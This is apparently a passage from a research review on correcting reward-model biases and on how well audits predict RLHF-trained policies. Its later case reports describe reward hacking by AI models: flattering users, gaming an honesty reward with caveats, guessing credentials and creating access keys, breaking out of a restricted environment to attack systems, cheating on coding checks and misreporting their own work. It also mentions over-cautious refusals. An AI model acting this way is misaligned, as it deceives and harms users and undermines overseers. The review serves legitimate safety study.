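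They also did not count refusals and other non-answers, which the grader would mark as wrong. They consider an increase in these unlikely, partly because no rescaling of the stated probabilities could undo the fall in accuracy. That argument rules out a change in how the policy uses the probability scale, but it does not rule out more non-answers, which would also lower accuracy. The steady MMLU score suggests that the policy kept most of its knowledge, so something about how it handled open-ended questions probably changed. Reading a sample of the failed answers might show what changed.

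The sycophancy result partly tests the theory. In a separate analysis, the same team examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people describing a dispute in which other Reddit users had judged them at fault. Among responses to the same post, and after adjusting for differences between models, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. If a length penalty increases traits that correlate with brevity, sycophancy should have increased in the GRPO runs, but it shows no clear trend. However, the untrained policy already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when questioned, which left limited room for an increase, and abandoning an answer is a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct.

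The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a length penalty can do serious damage that checks of length and multiple-choice accuracy miss, but weak evidence that optimisation pressure moved to confidence. It also omits two steps of the wider argument. The team chose the penalty by hand and reported no audit of the corrected reward on stored responses. They did not measure whether anyone preferred the shorter chat responses, which is the benefit developers want from a length correction.

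### Two published corrections under best-of-64

A second experiment does include an audit. Lamparth and colleagues applied two published length corrections to five reward models and used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. Fein and colleagues report the same figures, and the two papers share three authors, so the two count as one experiment.

One of the corrections is the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which fits a curve of score against length over pooled responses and subtracts it. The other, which Fein and colleagues developed, changes the reward model's internal calculation. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long vector $h$. Fein's team averages this vector over long responses and over short ones, and scales the difference between the two averages to length one. The result is a direction $p$ that represents length, called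 a *probe*. They then remove this direction from every response:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, the score changes from $w^{\top}h$ to

$$w^{\top}h - (w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h).$$

The deduction is the strength of the length signal in the response, $p^{\top}h$, times the reward's dependence on that signal, $w^{\top}p$. The correction therefore changes nothing if the reward does not depend on the signal, and it adds points to long responses if the reward model penalises length.

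Such reversed biases are common. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong and a correct solution to a school mathematics problem. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose, which is the familiar preference for length. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The Allen Institute for AI's model picked it 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% when it was verbose. Developers had trained these newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, so their correction seems to have overshot. The probe raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on verbose solutions to 76% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones.

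For the best-of-64 test, the team generated responses with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on others. The first table covers AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The win rate is the share of comparisons, adjusted for length, in which a judge model preferred the response picked by the corrected reward to the one picked by the original reward. A win rate of 50% means no change. Correlations are between score and length among responses to the same prompt.

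| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

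Calibration succeeded on the measure it targets, cutting the average size of the correlation between length and score across the pooled responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, though, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the five correlations changed sign. After calibration, the responses selected using two of the reward models were worse, those selected using two others were better, and those selected using the fifth did not clearly change. The probe improved the selections for four reward models and worsened them for the other.

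The mathematics problems of GSM8K have known answers, so no judge model is needed there.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, probe | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, calibrated | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
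| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Calibration introduced a bias toward longer solutions in the four newer models, and one of them lost 3.6 points of accuracy. The probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all the gain came from DeBERTa. The newer models had almost no length bias on these problems, so the probe had little to correct.

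### Why the probe transferred better

Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and the probe was trained on the same kind of comparison. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues took the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. Every prompt contributed equally to both averages, so differences between prompts cancelled out. Calibration instead used a pool of responses to different prompts, where length also varies with the kind of request. On AlpacaEval the pooled correlation was about three times as large as the one within prompts, so subtracting the pooled trend removed too much. On GSM8K the newer models scored longer solutions higher after calibration, which suggests that the pooled trend was negative, perhaps because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. Calibration then added points for length where no correction was needed.

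This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The two corrections differ both in the comparisons they learn from and in where they act, since one subtracts a function of length and the other edits the internal representation. Fitting the calibration curve after subtracting each prompt's average would show which difference matters. The comparison may also have put calibration at a disadvantage. The probe's developers ran it and left the calibration strength at its default of 1, although *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports the best benchmark results near 1.4. A stronger setting might well have worsened the overshoot on AlpacaEval, but the experiment didn't test one.

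The probe was also tested under favourable conditions. Its training responses came from the same language model and the same kinds of prompt as the test responses, so the audit distribution was very close to the reference policy's own. Fein and colleagues built a new probe for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from mathematics problems, because the choice of data matters for open-ended requests. Best-of-64 also moves at most 3.2 nats from the reference policy. These results show that a correction fitted on the reference policy's own responses can still work under mild optimisation, but they don't show what would happen in a long training run. Neither paper measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so those features could have drifted even where performance improved.

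Standard audits would have been a poor guide to the probe's value. A version built on mathematics problems lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because it is within a five-point margin, but most of the best-of-64 effects were also smaller than five points. The same probe slightly raised the pooled correlation between length and score for all four newer models, in one case from 0.369 to 0.441, so an auditor who looked only at that correlation would have rejected it.

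The correlation within prompts is a better diagnostic, but it doesn't determine the outcome either. The probe brought it almost to zero for AllenAI-Llama-8B, yet the resulting win rate of 46.2% was the worst in the AlpacaEval table. Calibration left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with the largest correlation in the table, but its picks still improved, possibly because a slight length penalty is useful when a small model's longer responses tend to be worse.

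### What remains after a length penalty

The closest independent evidence to the GRPO experiment comes from Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They used PPO with a length penalty as a baseline for their own method, which penalises a change in the policy's final-layer activity that they associate with reward hacking. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the length-penalised policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal.

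Lamparth's team cites the refusals as another case of optimisation pressure affecting an untargeted feature. But the evidence for them consists of examples, with no measurement of whether the policy trained without a penalty refused any less. Miao and colleagues name excessive caution as a typical pattern that reward models favour, so the penalty may have left an existing fault in place.

Their comparisons also suggest that the length penalty helped. With GPT-4 as the judge and Llama3-8B as the policy, their method beat plain PPO on four test sets by margins (wins minus losses) of 69, 68, 56 and 53 percentage points. Against PPO with the length penalty, the margins fell to 60, 34, 42 and 24. They also fell on all four sets with Llama2-7B. Comparing two policies through a common opponent is indirect, and plain PPO here seems to have had no KL penalty, which makes it easy to improve on. Still,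 this correction probably transferred but left other faults in place.

The length-controlled training in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also shortened responses without losing quality, so length corrections don't generally ruin a policy. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a small network to the relation between length and reward, and reports a smaller length bias with two model families. It also examines the lengths of the responses that best-of-N selected. Many papers omit this check of the targeted feature after optimisation, but length alone cannot show whether the selected responses were better.

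A reward correction can fail to remove even the bias it targets. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Ryan Park and others on direct preference optimisation. The policy's implicit reward depended only weakly on length over the training comparisons, but substantially over the policy's own responses. Adding a length penalty to the training made responses shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings, length still explained between 19% and 37% of the variance in implicit reward over the new policy's responses. An audit on the training comparisons would have greatly underestimated the problem both before and after the correction.

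### Better verifiers, same rubric

Corrections can also target errors of judgement rather than a surface feature such as length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one amounts to a reward correction.

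An audit before training compared both verifiers' judgements of the starting policy's responses with those of a reference panel of three leading models. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one on 92% of both. The verifier that agreed more with the panel also trained the better policy.

It did not show how the weak verifier's errors would grow. Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the policy's verifier newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The kinds of error barely changed. Both verifiers gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion,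 implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one.

The researchers then asked the same panel to compare the trained policy with the starting policy. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

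About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on whether the response was correct or left something out. Over training, responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational and that they ran each configuration only once.

This correction transferred to the trained policy. In judgements made without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak verifier scored 2.26 points below the starting model for overall quality on medical questions and 1.65 below it on science questions. With the strong verifier, the gaps were 0.95 and 0.31. A developer who compared only the two trained policies would see a large improvement and miss that both were worse than the starting model.

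An outside benchmark revealed only part of the problem. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the weak verifier's policy peaked at update 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, which exposed the verifier's errors. The strong verifier's policy kept improving to the end, even though the panel without a rubric preferred the starting model. About three quarters of the HealthBench score also depends on what a response contains, so the benchmark favours much the same behaviour as the training reward.

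Experiments with a known flaw would make such cases easier to interpret. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers deliberately bias the verifier and observe how the policy learns to exploit it. Researchers could also use this testbed to remove the bias, train again, and measure separately how much of the original flaw remains and which new flaws appear.

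## Comparisons and surveys: how well audit scores predict trained policies

Individual failures show that an audit can mislead, but developers also need to know how often this happens. Measuring that requires many reward models, each with an audit score and a policy optimised against it. Most such studies compare separate reward models rather than one model before and after a correction, so they provide only indirect evidence about corrections. In these studies, a very low audit score reliably predicts a poor policy, but differences among good scores predict policy quality much less well, especially when the policy is trained with PPO.

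### Ten reward models with graded label noise

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a different share of the pairs for each model. Each model in turn stood in for the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. They measured how often each proxy agreed with the stand-in about which of two benchmark responses was better. They also optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO without a KL penalty, and compared the resulting gain in true reward with the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

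The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which implies that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better result about 83% of the time under best-of-N and 73% under PPO, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted best-of-N results on those prompts fairly well (0.61) but barely predicted PPO results (0.15).

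One of their findings seems to count against auditing on the policy's own responses. When the team replaced the benchmark's responses with samples from the starting model, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative test pairs compared top-ranked responses with middling ones for PPO, and middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N. This fits the theory, because harder optimisation depends more on accuracy among responses that the starting model rarely writes.

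Random label swaps produce noisy reward models, whereas corrections usually target a systematic bias such as a preference for length. All ten reward models also started from the same model as the policy. Both choices probably made accuracy a better predictor than it would be in practice, although leaving out the KL penalty made the PPO test harsher than usual. Even under these conditions, proxies with similar accuracy behaved differently. As N grew, the true score hardly fell with one stand-in for the true reward, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another.

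### A benchmark that predicts best-of-N but not PPO

For most prompts in *RewardBench 2*, a reward model has to pick the one correct response from four. *RewardBench 2* scored 113 reward models and used each to choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen responses' average performance on seven other tasks, so it is a good guide to best-of-N performance.

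They then trained the same model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before training, its average score on nine tasks was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, at least moderately accurate | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family, inaccurate | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, but trained on comparisons for other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
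| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The inaccurate reward models trained clearly worse policies, so the benchmark can screen out bad ones. But among the nine in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published figures, is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs. The highest scorer of all 17 trained a policy that barely improved on its starting point. With only the three inaccurate models left out, the benchmark score correlates at about 0.65 with best-of-N performance and −0.72 with PPO performance. The −0.72 partly reflects which models the team chose, since the Llama-based ones scored highest and came from the wrong family.

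The mismatch was small, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Nobody has established why it matters so much. The developers found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own model family, but did not test whether this causes the poor PPO results. A difference in reward scale could also contribute. The gap remained when they lowered $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325, which is equivalent to multiplying every score by about 1.5, but a larger difference in scale is still possible. They reported each run's best intermediate checkpoint, which would hide any decline late in training.

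Lamparth and colleagues cite these results to support their theorem that a correction's effect can depend on the reference policy. The experiment matches the theorem only loosely, because it varied the reward model and kept the policy fixed. The results do support the broader point that a benchmark score alone cannot measure a reward model's usefulness, which also depends on the policy.

Using several benchmarks would not have helped much. Across the 17 reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other tests, which also failed to predict the PPO results.

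This is a particular problem for judging corrections, because they often change a benchmark score by a few points or less, as the length probe from Fein and colleagues did. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a difference of almost 19 points had no visible effect on the trained policy. Such a benchmark can help detect a correction that has badly damaged a reward model, but it can't be used to tell which of two reasonable versions will train the better policy.

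An earlier experiment gave some evidence of this. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model against four reward models. At each of two sizes, they trained one reward model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and one on a mixture of datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
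| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

(The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so they are comparable only within a column.)

As Lamparth and colleagues point out, the reward model with the highest benchmark score trained the weakest PPO policy. But that policy was the weakest by only 0.2 points, and all four were within 1.2 points of each other. The order could easily be chance, because there is only one reported figure per reward model and no measure of variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that a lead of almost 19 points on the benchmark brought no visible benefit.

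### Two judges with equal accuracy and opposite results

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest contrast in *R-Align*, a study of *generative reward models*, which are language models that compare two responses in writing and then name the better one. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two such judges, Qwen3-14B and the specialised RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general requests, but average performance collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge.

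The two judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, so Lai and colleagues looked at the reasons the judges gave. In one example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. The team used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the judges' reasons with those in a reference judgement, and counted a correct verdict as *spurious* if its reasons missed the main ones in the reference.

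| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious share of correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Spurious share, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then proposed a stricter score that counts a correct verdict only if its reasons are also sound. Across the policies they trained, this score correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

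Much of that difference depends on the RRM-32B run. The correlations appear to cover just seven policies. The published results for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score, and six policies are too few to separate those ranges. Ordinary accuracy was thus a fair guide to the other judges, but it did not flag RRM-32B, which ruined its policy. Developers most need an audit to catch judges like that.

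The stricter score also uses only stored responses, so it offers no guarantee either, but it shows that a better-designed audit might detect problems that ordinary accuracy misses. Independent tests are still needed because the team that devised the score also trained some of the judges to do well on it. A judge's stated reasons also may not be what determined its verdict.

In the same experiments, the team also retrained judges, which is close to correcting a reward, and compared the resulting policies. Rewarding the 8-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 data from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it scored slightly lower on average than the policy trained with the original judge (57.6 against 58.1). Rewarding the judge for sound reasons as well gave similar accuracy (89.8%) and a policy with a higher average score (59.7).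 However, that policy scored only 26.9 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 35.0 for the policy trained with the original judge.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A policy can also fail to improve without exploiting any error. Razin and colleagues proved that learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They also measured the effect in experiments.

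They trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, using a public reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxy rewards on different mixtures of the starting policy's responses and stored responses from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between true-reward scores while keeping every ranking the same. They then put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows the sixth proxy, the proxies trained on the two most extreme mixtures, and the true reward.

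| Reward | Variance over the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on stored responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with differences shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with shrunken differences between scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward directly. It lost this advantage with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.51 with accuracy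 on stored responses. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial sixth reward, which combined perfect accuracy with very low variance. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

Slow learning and exploitation need different responses, and a developer can tell them apart by watching the proxy reward. If the scores vary too little, the proxy reward and the true reward both barely rise, and longer training may help. If the policy is exploiting an error, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, and longer training makes it worse. Razin and colleagues saw the second pattern with the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B. Its scores varied the most for every policy tested, and it produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce a larger gain in true reward. The RRM-32B collapse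 also looks like exploitation, since the reward kept rising. For the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2*, it is impossible to tell from the final scores alone which failure occurred.

Accuracy still protects against exploitation if developers measure it on relevant responses. The five trained proxies ranked in almost the opposite order for accuracy on stored responses as on the policy's own responses, and Razin and colleagues report that proxies accurate only on stored responses are poor for training and tend to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no such advantage in measuring accuracy on the starting model's responses, possibly because their ten reward models were all trained on the same responses and differed only in label noise.

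These results also help explain why benchmarks predict best-of-N better than PPO. Best-of-N, like accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores, so it works just as well when the differences between scores are small. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

### What thirty published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and classified the evidence in each.

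| Evidence about the optimised policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but without a full set of off-target measurements | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on true reward | 13 |

The evidence for hidden failures is weaker than the first row suggests. For two of the five works, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and the probe from Fein and colleagues, it comes only from the best-of-64 re-test by Lamparth's team. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* itself reported that its correction raised accuracy on the RewardBench audit by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models, and that policies trained on the corrected scores improved their length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

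Two more of the five tested the same method, which balances the training comparisons by length. In the original work, the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO on one dataset and 44% on another. An ordinary audit would have given warning of the loss on the second dataset, where the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 and the reward model's accuracy dropped by 6.9 points. The audit also agreed with the policy's results when a second team tried the method. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and the policy lost more comparisons than it won.

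The remaining work, by Ryan Park and others, adds a length penalty to direct preference optimisation. On summaries of Reddit posts, at one value of $\beta$, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither analysis can account for variation between runs.

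The twelve works in the second row report that the correction produced a better policy than the original reward did. In one of them, the length-controlled win rate rose from 33% to 52% while responses became shorter. Lamparth and colleagues still decline to certify these corrections, because the improvement might be accompanied by a loss that the test does not detect. This happened in their own GRPO experiment, where multiple-choice accuracy held steady despite such a loss. Three of the twelve works also track response length, and one of those three tracks refusals as well. None of the 30 works measures the trained policy's confidence.

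Gains reported in the original paper may also fail to replicate. ODIN, one of the twelve, trains separate reward components for length and quality. Two later teams re-implemented it, and neither found an advantage over the uncorrected reward. These results are not decisive, because one team compared policies whose responses differed in length, and the other team's ODIN policy did worse than its starting model, so the re-implementation may have failed.

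In their table, Lamparth and colleagues mark only one of the last thirteen works as "not measured" and the other twelve as "not isolated". This is more precise than their description of all thirteen as not measuring a change in the policy's true reward. Some of these works trained policies but did not compare the corrected and uncorrected rewards under otherwise equal conditions. The theoretical objection to audit scores applies most directly to the others, which trained no policy and relied on benchmark accuracy.

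The survey's main conclusion is that none of the 30 works provides enough evidence to certify a successful correction. Lamparth and colleagues set this standard, which requires measurements of a stated list of off-target features that earlier authors had no particular reason to report. Missing measurements leave the outcome unknown and are not evidence that a correction failed. The twelve reported gains are not a success rate either, since researchers who propose a method usually choose the tests and are more likely to publish good results. Collecting the missing evidence would often take little work, because teams that have already optimised policies could measure confidence, flattery and refusals in new samples from them without retraining.

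## Case reports: fixes that held on the tested prompts and failed elsewhere

Companies usually test the trained language model itself on many kinds of prompt before releasing it. Many of the 30 surveyed works did less than this, so the companies' reports show which failures can survive tests of the optimised policy. But companies choose which failures to publish, and they seldom repeat a large training run with one change undone. A case can therefore prove that a kind of failure happens, but not how common it is, and usually not exactly what caused it.

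### A reward for users' approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

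OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

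Suppose the main signal deducts one point per unit of flattery, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. With any one change, a unit of flattery still lowers the reward by 0.6 points, but with all three it raises the reward by 0.2. If the reward is linear and its features are uncorrelated, the policy is less flattering than the reference policy after any one change but more flattering after all three. Each change also increases flattery on its own, so measuring flattery directly could have given an early warning.

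No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The update generally did well on the company's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tried the model thought it felt slightly off, but they were not looking specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

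The problem was what these checks measured. Thumbs ratings served both as a reward and as one of the A/B test's measures, so if users tend to approve of agreeable answers, the same error raises both. A gap between stored responses and the policy's own responses cannot explain the failure, because all the checks used the new model's responses, and the A/B test also used real users' prompts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

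OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings signal. That signal was a new addition to the reward rather than a correction of a known flaw, so the case is better evidence about release tests than about corrections.

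### Rewards that affected other prompts

Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training with a changed reward on some prompts can also change the responses to others. The exponential formula for the optimal policy does not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear example of the effect.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt with instructions to be playfully enthusiastic. OpenAI trained this style with a reward that applied only when that prompt was present. The reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

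To find the cause, OpenAI compared training-run outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This within-prompt audit of the policy's own outputs identified the faulty reward once the investigators knew which words to look for. Few people would have put goblins on a list of off-target features beforehand. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but even then the company did not consider the level especially alarming.

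OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had that personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of the words. Outputs from earlier training can enter such data, so removing a faulty reward may not remove the habit it produced. A test of the complete fix would require a model trained with neither the reward nor the affected data, and GPT-5.5 does not meet that condition.

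Anthropic saw a similar spread in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the same run, the model exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model learned these habits, and changed the training tasks.

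Of these cases, the honesty reward comes closest to a correction that the optimised policy exploits. Honest answers often admit uncertainty, so caveats are a reasonable sign of honesty in ordinary responses, but a policy can add caveats without becoming more honest. The resulting excess of caveats is roughly the opposite of the fault in Lamparth's length-penalty experiment, where the policy became overconfident. Anthropic noticed the problem during training and could undo it with little effort. The case shows that a model can game such a reward, but we can't tell from it how much the model's actual honesty changed.

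### Training tasks checked with weaker models

When a model learns to use a computer, its reward comes from an *environment*, which has a task, a simulated computer and a check for success. A flaw in any of these can let the model earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Developers look for flaws by having existing models attempt the task, so those attempts make up the audit distribution.

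Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how tests of its training environments missed flaws. Some computer tasks opened on a login screen but did not supply a password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common credentials or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys. Anthropic had tested new environments for such flaws, but with older models that were too weak to find some of them. It also had not retested its older environments after improving the tests.

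Giving a weak model more attempts can reveal flaws that it exploits only rarely. Anthropic found that weaker models uncover more of the hacks used by later models when they get much more computing time and specially designed tools and prompts. Flaws that only a stronger model can exploit still go undetected.

The company then tested the behaviour on computer tasks that had not shown the flaw in training. When given a login screen but no password, every production Claude model tried to guess one in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of attempts. Anthropic concluded that the habit had generalised from training. But this test does not measure how much the flawed environments contributed, because all the models guessed at the same rate and Anthropic did not compare them with a model trained without such environments. On a separate set of new computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 reward-hacked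 about 15% of the time.

A controlled experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence of cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments with known or suspected opportunities for reward hacking. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model then broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Training on many environments with flawed rewards can therefore cause serious misbehaviour on tasks outside those environments.

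Anthropic has tried to remove such environments more than once. In April 2026, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for hacking, broken tasks or other faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. After the login problem, the company examined every computer-use environment and found that about half either encouraged hacking or left an opportunity for it. It withdrew these from future training until it could improve them. This came too late for Mythos 5.1's training, so that model's results do not show whether the repair worked.

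There is better news from coding. Anthropic used automated classifiers to search for misconduct in samples of the models' own training episodes.

| Behaviour and environments | Earlier Claude models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward, coding environments | 0.12–0.44% | 0.06% |
| False reports about its own work, shared environments | 0.16–0.59% | 0.18% |
| Credential misuse, environments in use since the earliest models | below 0.01% | 0% |
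| Credential misuse, all of Mythos 5.1's environments | – | 0.43% |

Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating half as often as the best earlier model, but it still attempted to cheat frequently. On the environments it shared with recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. The low rate of rewarded cheating therefore seems to be due more to environments that don't reward cheating than to a policy that has stopped attempting it. Anthropic also cautions that each model trained on a different mix of environments, which may account for part of the improvement.

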